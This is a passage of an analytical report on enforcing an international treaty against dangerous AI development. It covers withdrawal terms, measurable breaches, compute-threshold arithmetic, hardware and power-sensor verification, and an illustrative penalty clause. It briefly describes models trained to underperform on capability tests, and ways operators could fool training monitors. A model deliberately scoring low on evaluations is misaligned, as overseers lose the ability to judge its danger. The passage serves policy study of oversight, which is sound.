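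Waivers would bring back discretionary votes, which governments could use to favour their allies. Published criteria and a cap on the total number of waivers would limit this. The parties would also need to rule out waivers for the most dangerous work, even under strong pressure. A government that was refused a waiver might leave the treaty.

### Would states sign MIRI's exit terms?

MIRI's draft agreement allows a state to withdraw for "supreme interests" but tries to remove the reward for leaving. The state must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must place its advanced chip-making equipment and any AI chip clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s under control approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or permanently disable them. If the state pursues superintelligence after it leaves, the other parties may still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort,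 military force.

The reason for taking the chips is that a state that left with its data centres intact could pass the draft's limit on training the same day. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, while 100,000 would need about three hours at the same efficiency. A notice period is therefore of little use unless the state also gives up its chips.

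Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft goes further than past withdrawal clauses, and they say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A state with few chips would give up little by signing, but for one with 100,000 H100s, the hardware alone would have cost about $3 billion at mid-2025 prices, and its companies would lose the services that ran on it. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* adds that fewer governments are likely to accept penalties for staying out of a treaty than penalties for breaking one, because they regard the former as less legitimate.

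The United States and China, the Council's first members, would have the most to surrender. Each would want terms that kept the other in the treaty, but would have to accept the same terms itself. By Hovi and Skodvin's reasoning, each country's support would depend on whether it valued keeping the other in more than its own freedom to leave. A government convinced that superintelligence threatens everyone might well sign, partly to bind successors who could take the risk less seriously. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of wealth or military power probably would not sign.

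Even after signing, a major power that had decided to race could keep its chips and dare the others to act, much as North Korea kept its reactor. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. One is to build chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. A departing state would then lose the use of its chips even if it refused to hand them over. But every member would have to let its rivals be able to shut down its data centres even while it was complying, which may be harder to accept than the terms in the draft.

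## Which breaches of an AI treaty could be measured well enough?

If a treaty body could switch off chips remotely, it could easily carry out a severe penalty. But for the penalty to be automatic, inspectors would need to be able to establish a breach without much argument. Some breaches of an AI treaty would be as easy to establish as a late tax return, while others would depend on experts' opinions about what a computer program might do.

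### Six tests for an automatic trigger

A breach is well suited to an automatic trigger if it meets six conditions:

- The parties agree on a unit, as the tuna commission does with tonnes.
- Inspectors can observe the quantity.
- Inspectors know how often their method gives false positives and how often it misses breaches.
- Inspectors can attribute the breach to a state.
- A party cannot easily obey the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.
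- The breach is closely connected to the harm that the parties want to prevent.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set its limit in an exact unit, and foreign stations could record the signal from an explosion, but for years American analysts misjudged the error in their estimates. The table applies the six tests to nine possible breaches of an AI treaty. The ratings are rough judgements based on the technology of late 2026.

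| Breach | Agreed unit | Observable | Known error rate | Attributable | Hard to game | Close to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Refusal of inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Skipped pre-release tests | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Undeclared chip cluster | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
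| Training above a compute threshold | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Banned research | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Model with a dangerous capability | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inadequate safeguards | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful use | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The last column runs roughly opposite to the others, because the breaches that matter most are the hardest to measure and the easiest one to measure does no harm by itself.

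### Deadlines and locked doors

Procedural breaches are the easiest to measure because the treaty can define in advance exactly what counts as one. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and requires an updated register at least every 90 days. Parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Checking whether a party met these deadlines only requires comparing dates.

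A declaration filed on time can still be false, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. But a register makes later discoveries much easier to judge. If inspectors find 1,000 chips that a party left out, they don't need to work out what the chips were computing, because the omission is already a breach.

A state can stop inspectors from learning what is inside a building, but only by openly refusing them access. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define this refusal as a procedural breach, and that the other parties could presume the state is hiding a more serious one, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. A state may claim, as Iran did, that safe access is impossible. A treaty that set a deadline in hours and listed a few valid excuses would leave less to argue about.

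Skipped tests are also easy to establish when a company releases a model publicly, because the release date is known and the company either filed the test report or didn't. They are harder to establish when a company uses a new model only internally, for example to speed up its own research.

Since a late form injures nobody, only a light penalty would be proportionate, though light penalties are also the easiest to carry out.

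### Why danger is hard to measure

A model's ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon is much more closely tied to harm than a form filed late, but there is no unit for measuring how dangerous that ability is. Evaluators usually give a model a series of tasks and count its successes. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators prompted it badly, or that the developer trained it to do poorly on the test.

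*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluations as still at an early stage. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used, and the company would want to be sure that the inspectors could not steal it. Even if engineers solved those security problems, many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify. Anthropic had this difficulty with its own biology tests.

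A treaty could replace the judgement with a number, such as a maximum score on a named test. But Baker and colleagues point out that the limit could be in the wrong place even if the score were perfectly verified. Developers would also have a reason to make their models score low on that test.

Safeguards raise a similar problem, because they may be adequate against one attacker and useless against another who knows a new trick. Inspectors could more easily confirm that an independent team had spent an agreed number of hours attacking the safeguards and had published its results. A treaty that required this testing would replace a judgement about danger with a procedural duty, though a company could comply and still have weak safeguards.

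Harmful use is sometimes obvious from the damage, but investigators would have to show that AI contributed to the damage. They would also have to decide which state was responsible if a criminal in one country used a model that a company had trained in a second country and ran in a third.

Banned research would be the hardest breach to measure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated review of a company's code. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable systems, which would make interviews practical while humans still do most of the research. But he reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and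 DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the later stages of such research, because some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips.

### The arithmetic of a compute limit

A compute threshold is the most developed proposal for a substantive limit. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

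An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. In practice chips spend time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve half of that. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep unregistered, would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with such a cluster could therefore reach 10²² FLOP and evade the monitoring rule in roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

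These times depend on assumptions such as numerical precision. At 16-bit precision, the same chips run half as fast and would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore specifies how to count operations at different precisions, because parties that agreed on a limit could otherwise disagree about whether a run had exceeded it.

Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which named a ban threshold: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table uses the same assumptions to show how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit.

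| Limit | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent, if nobody tried to conceal them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state hid its chips, outsiders could not rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten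 think further work could trace most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, with a fair chance that nobody would notice. The same cluster would need 32 years to break a 10²⁷ limit. The higher limit is easier to enforce but allows much more capable models.

A violator could also split its chips among different buildings. Ten groups of 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days if they could work together without losing speed. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have to discover that the groups were connected.

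### How thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The ban would no longer cover it, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days.

The decline may be much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, the same drop would take about 13 months. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

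The parties could lower the limit as methods improve. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A treaty could instead cut the limit by two-thirds every year unless the parties voted to keep it. The parties would then not have to agree on each cut, but the limit would ban harmless work if methods improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, and allow dangerous work if they improved faster.

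The draft bans research into better training methods to try to slow how quickly its most easily measured substantive limit becomes outdated. That limit would therefore depend on a ban whose breaches inspectors could hardly measure.

Computation is also moving from training to use. Newer models often answer better when they spend longer reasoning. The draft's definition of training covers only computation that adjusts a model's internal settings, so a company could give its model a hundred times more computation per answer without adding to the training total. Inspectors could try to monitor use as well, but Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. A training limit works best before anyone has built a dangerous model, because it cannot contain one that already exists.

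### How ready is verification?

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They think whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. Their other three sources of evidence are security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power or other physical signals. They expect violators could probably get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

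Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar view in 2024. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors could enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras straight away, but they would still not know what the chips were doing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools.

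Some of those tools are simple in principle. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, another device can answer in its place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that H100 chips also contain counters that could help enforce a limit on FLOP, but it reports a low readiness rating for on-chip mechanisms and no working prototypes.

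Researchers have recently made progress in detecting AI training with power sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from ordinary AI use and from other computing with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When the software had not seen a disguise before, it detected at least 99% of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, which hides small updates among ordinary use, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in current during each update raised that to at least 98%.

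In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what permitted work looked like on an H200 and flagged anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

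The operator could also sabotage the monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work. Adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recordings was enough to make one kind of hidden training undetectable. Kimpson found that the monitor then raised no alarms that would reveal the problem.

Both experiments used a single chip, and evidence from larger systems is thinner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a method for whole data centres on simulated data, because real measurements were unavailable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would keep a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that auditors could later demand the matching data. They had not built one, but thought a small team of engineers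 could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

Two companies have begun pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own system for repeating declared computations on a rack of H200s to check that the results match. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. These trials should eventually supply the error rates that a trigger needs.

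In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". They group verification methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. For now, a missing register, a refusal to let inspectors in or an undeclared row of chips could support an automatic penalty. A suspicious power reading could justify little more than an automatic inspection.

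### The EU's rebuttable number

The European Union already uses a compute threshold in law. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. Crossing the threshold leads to closer supervision instead of a fine, because it is not a breach.

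Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This is reasonable because a company knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. The company can also submit evidence that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks despite its size. If the Commission rejects the evidence, it continues to class the model as posing systemic risks, and the company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

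The threshold starts the process, but the Commission can also place a model below it in the same category if the model's abilities or reach warrant it, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

A treaty could copy this arrangement for its milder consequences. Crossing a compute threshold would automatically bring inspectors and a duty to test the model, and the developer would have a fixed period to show at a hearing that the model was harmless. Those running the hearing would still have to judge how dangerous the model was, which is hard to measure. But the developer would have to supply the evidence, and the inspectors could stay while it did so.

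## Could an AI treaty commit in advance to even enforcement?

The European Commission can apply its compute threshold because it has authority over companies that offer their models in the EU. Nobody has similar authority over the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They would have to agree beforehand to a penalty that neither could later block, and as of late 2026 neither has come close.

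### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026 six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Duball calls the approach self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

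Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

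Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). But these fines apply to companies, and the Commission decides whether to impose them. No government has yet accepted an automatic penalty for breaking an AI agreement with another government.

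### Who could block a finding?

Researchers have suggested several ways to enforce such an agreement. The designs differ most in who could stop a finding or a response.

| Design | Who finds a breach | Who decides the response | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of two powers | The United States and China together | The same council, or any party acting alone as a last resort | Either power |
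| Certification and trade bans | An international certifier | Members' own laws, in advance | Whoever controls the certifier |
| Conditional pause | National AI safety institutes | The government of the developer's country | That government |
| Chips with built-in rules | The chip | The rule, in advance | Any state whose signature a new rule needs |
| Fear of a race | Each state, from its own evidence | Each state | Nobody, since there is no joint decision |

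The council of two powers comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus, and does not exclude a member accused of a breach. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator", but it could hardly be neutral if one of its two members were accused.

Suppose American satellites and an informant suggest that China is training a model above the treaty's limit. The United States raises its concern, and China must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is poor, the United States can request an inspection at short notice. The Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China can block it, just as it can block a finding of violation. The United States could do the same if China accused it. A third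 country could avoid an inspection or a finding of violation only if the United States or China chose to block it.

Other parts of the draft make restraint the default. A training run between the monitoring threshold and the ban needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can stop it. The draft also orders chips switched off when the technical body cannot verify how their owner is using them, even if nobody has proved a breach. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception here, so the United States and China could each keep their own unverified chips running.

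As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act alone, first with measures such as sanctions and then, if necessary, with sabotage or force. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States could block a finding that its own airstrike was unjustified. Both powers could attack almost anyone else, but few states could attack either of them.

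Certification would remove more of the discretion. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, suggested an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. In the stronger version, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. If a country lost its certificate, the bans would apply without a new vote, and an ally that kept trading with it would risk losing its own certificate. Sparing a violator would therefore require states to work together, as punishing one does under most treaties.

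Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could unravel if a few key markets left. If the United States lost its certificate, its partners would have to choose between American AI and trade with certified countries. Each partner that chose American AI would shrink the certified market and make it easier for the next to do the same. The proposal also leaves open who would govern the certifier. It could belong to the UN, operate independently or be a partnership with companies. Its board could give powerful states extra votes or permanent seats, which those states could use to protect themselves. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

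*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would leave the finding of unacceptable risk to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A developer that trained a model above a compute threshold would have to satisfy the institutes that its risks were acceptable. If the institutes found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments in the treaty "should ensure its development is paused". The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, which helps when danger is hard to measure. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other governments might have to rely on its results. A government that wanted to protect its leading company could influence its institute or fail to order the pause.

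### Could chips enforce the treaty themselves?

In *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe hardware that could prevent forbidden work. A chip might, for example, block training above a compute limit unless the model had passed certain safety checks. Nobody would have to vote on a penalty, because the hardware would stop the breach from happening.

States would still have to agree on the rules. In the basic design, a small group of major powers must all sign each update, which expires after a set period, such as three months. If no new update arrives by then, the chips lock. This forces everyone to adopt the latest rules, but also lets one power threaten to shut down the whole system by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority of the signing powers could extend the old rules when they cannot all agree on new ones.

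They also consider replacing the veto with a large majority. If a new rule needed 10 of 15 votes, six votes could block it. A state that could not gather six could not stop a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by its own companies, so major powers would probably insist on a veto.

Built-in rules have advantages over an ordinary promise. A government that changed its mind could not rewrite them alone, and if it started making unrestricted chips, other governments would have time to notice and react. But dangerous work would have to be detectable from technical information alone, and whether a computation is harmful often depends on what someone does with the result. A state might also secretly learn to bypass the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign changes that would prevent this. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that controls able to resist a competent government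 would take another two to five years to develop.

### Is the fear of a race enough?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a treaty against superintelligence would need much enforcement, writing that the fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough". They argue that a race could lead to war, to AI that nobody can control, or to a dangerous concentration of power at home. If both governments understood this, each would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if it expected the other to.

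Suppose, for example, that each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. Inspections could miss a lot and still give each side that much confidence.

The conclusion changes if a government thinks winning alone is worth 12. It then does better by racing whatever the other government does, and it would match the other's restraint only if racing alone carried a penalty of more than 2. So whether a treaty needs penalties depends on how dangerous leaders think the race is. The American government does not seem to share the fear that the argument requires. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of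 the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Aarne and Petrie make a similar calculation with milder assumptions. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power, and the first state to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, they find that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A simple version gives roughly the same result. If staying is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, leaving is worth 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, so staying is better when the risk is above about 11%. If a government thinks winning is worth three times today's balance, the risk has to exceed about 56% for staying to be better.

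### The same rule, different burdens

The easiest of the three conditions to meet for even enforcement is having the same trigger for every party. MIRI's draft, for example, sets the same training limits for everyone, though its two-member Council can apply them unevenly.

Detection is harder to equalise. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. Inspectors could visit every data centre in a country with 20, but only 2% of them in a country with 1,000. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security, and a major military power is likely to have more of these sites. The United States and China would receive all the information the technical body collects, which they could combine with their own intelligence. Other parties would have to trust what those two and the technical body told them.

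The burden of a penalty would vary even more, because a few companies control most of the supply of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. If chip sales stopped, a country that imports all its chips would gradually lose computing power. A ban on sales would hurt China less, because China has a growing supply chain of its own, and would hardly work against the United States without American companies' cooperation. The ban would also depend on Taiwan, which might have no vote, since the draft expects it to follow the agreement without formally joining. A country that rents its computing from foreign data centres could lose access immediately.

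Drafters could tie the penalty to each party's computing capacity, which might range from 2,000 H100s, or their equivalent, in a small state to 5 million in a large one.

| Penalty | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off 1,000 chips | Loses 0.02% of capacity | Loses 50% of capacity |
| Switch off 10% of chips | Loses 500,000 chips | Loses 200 chips |

The second rule is fairer, but it rewards a state for declaring fewer chips than it owns. The treaty could discourage this by counting any hidden chips twice. The technical body could also abuse its power to count, for instance by classifying a rival's ordinary servers as AI chips. And losing a tenth of capacity would still affect countries differently. One might lose some video generation, while another might lose the computers that run its hospitals' software.

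### Deposits, suspensions and shared switches

A penalty also has to work when the violator doesn't want to pay. Antigua won its WTO case against the United States but had no good way to make it pay. A deposit would partly solve this problem. Each party would hand over money when it joined, and if it broke the treaty, an outside institution would pay that money to the other parties.

The deposit would have to exceed what a state would save by ignoring the penalty. Suppose the penalty is to switch off 10% of a party's chips for 90 days, and an hour on one chip is worth $2. Obeying would cost the party about $430 for every chip it owns. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so a deposit of 2% of the hardware's value, or about $625 a chip, would make obeying cheaper than losing the deposit. The large state would deposit about $3.1 billion and the small one $1.25 million.

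The bank holding the deposit would answer to the government where it operates, and that government could freeze the account. Splitting the deposit among institutions in several countries would reduce this danger. A rich state might also decide that a breach was worth losing the deposit, especially if it expected to gain a lasting military advantage.

Under reciprocal suspension, which needs no bank, the other parties would stop giving the violator some benefit, as they do under trade agreements. They could withhold chip sales, access to data centres or shared research. They should not suspend the training limit itself, because answering one dangerous training run with several others would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. However, a state with nothing to withhold could not punish a violator, and a state that wanted to leave the treaty could use another state's minor breach as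 an excuse to suspend its own duties.

Giving states shared control over shutting off a country's AI chips would be the strongest and most dangerous penalty. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that run only with a current licence. If any one of five states can renew the licence, a single ally can protect a violator, because the chips switch off only when all five refuse. If all five must renew it, any one of them can shut down an innocent rival. Requiring three signatures would prevent both problems, but any three states could still act together against the others. Whatever the number required, a hacker who broke into the system might switch off a whole country's AI.

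A guaranteed minimum would limit the damage from a shut-off. Aarne and Petrie describe one option in which small clusters could always run anything, and chips could always run models that the authorities had once approved as safe. A shut-off would then stop a country from developing new AI but leave its existing services working.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines some of these ideas. It is only an illustration and does not come from any existing draft. It relies mainly on procedural breaches, which are the easiest to establish.

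1. *Pause.* A party shall switch off the chips concerned for 14 days if it files a declaration more than seven days late, keeps inspectors out for 24 hours, holds an unregistered cluster above the size limit, or lets a training run exceed its declared total. The pause begins when the technical body certifies the breach, and no vote may delay it.
2. *Hearing.* Within ten days, three experts shall decide whether the certified facts are true, using whatever evidence they have by then. The technical body shall draw them by lot from a standing list, leaving out citizens of the accused state and of any state that supplied evidence. If they do not confirm the facts, the pause ends and the other parties pay for the lost computing time.
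3. *Penalty.* If the experts confirm the facts, the party shall keep part of its declared capacity switched off for 90 days: 1% for a late declaration and 10% for any other breach. If it refuses, it loses its deposit, and the other parties shall stop selling it AI chips until it complies. The penalty stands unless three-quarters of the other parties vote to stop it.

In a treaty with 40 parties, an accused state would need 30 of the other 39 votes to escape enforcement. Its accuser would need a certificate from the technical body and a ruling from the experts, whereas under snapback a single government could restore sanctions based on its own belief that Iran had broken the deal.

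### A small state's hidden cluster

Inspectors find 300 unregistered chips in a warehouse belonging to the small state. They count them, the technical body certifies the breach, and the state switches the chips off. The experts confirm the facts a week later. Adding the hidden chips to the register brings the state's total to 2,300, and it must keep 230 of those off for 90 days.

The clause works best in this case because the state imports all its chips, which gives it good reason to obey, and the penalty would barely affect other countries. The main weakness is that inspectors might never find a cluster this small.

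### A US company's overshoot

Suppose an American company declares a training run of 8 × 10²³ operations, but its records show 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold for a ban in MIRI's draft. The company says inspectors counted the operations incorrectly, so the experts check its records and rule against it. The pause takes effect only if Congress has already given the government power to order the company to turn off its chips. Without such a law, the company could go to court and keep running them.

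The penalty is much harder to carry out. If the United States is the large state in the table, it must switch off 500,000 chips. The government could start with the offender's chips, but other companies might lose capacity too, and so might their customers abroad. Those customers' governments might supply many of the 30 votes needed to stop the penalty. They would not have the same reason to vote to protect the small state. The override would therefore favour the state whose penalty does more harm to others, even though the voting rule is the same for both.

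The company may also have finished its model by the time of the hearing. Switching off the chips would not erase the model, and the company could run it elsewhere. A better clause would require inspectors to lock up the model during the hearing, but they could not be sure they had found every copy.

### China refuses an inspection

If China kept inspectors out of a data centre that it said was a military site, the technical body would certify the refusal after 24 hours. Nobody would dispute what happened, so the hearing would be short, and China would be unlikely to find 30 votes to stop the penalty. The illustrative clause would at least produce a clear finding. Under MIRI's draft, China could have blocked approval of the inspection, so there might have been no refusal to punish.

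It may not produce much else. Inspectors outside the gate cannot confirm that the chips inside are off, although satellite images and power readings might help. If China had as many chips as the large state, it would lose about $3.1 billion, a small sum to a government that believed the site could decide a future war. China could also replace some of the lost imports with its own chips. The other parties would then have to choose between stronger sanctions, force and giving up, because the clause cannot settle that question.

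If the United States refused an inspection, the same clause would apply, but a ban on chip sales would hurt it even less.

### A false alarm

Inspectors report an unregistered cluster of 300 chips in a country that has followed the rules. The owner moved the chips with permission, but the technical body recorded the wrong serial numbers. The experts find the mistake on the sixth day and end the pause. At $2 an hour for each chip, the pause has cost the country $86,400, which the other parties repay.

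A mistake at a site with 100,000 chips would cost $28.8 million over the same six days, and money would not make up for the lead a rival company gained. Parties might also file false tips to slow each other down. The clause could charge a party for evidence it knew was false, but the experts would have trouble proving what a foreign intelligence agency had known.

### Getting both powers to accept it

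The United States and China could also weaken the clause before any breach. They might block appointments to the list of experts, as the United States did with the WTO's judges, or withhold the technical body's budget. Fixing the funding in advance and letting experts serve until they are replaced would help, but the two countries could still refuse to sign the treaty.

The United States and China might accept a much smaller version of the clause first. MIRI sketches a gradual path in which the two countries open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate verifiable limits on training while testing verification methods together. The clause could begin at the notification stage, with a late notice as its only trigger and a 1% reduction in capacity as its only penalty. The two governments would then find out whether each would switch off chips when a rule required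 it, at a time when a refusal would do little harm.
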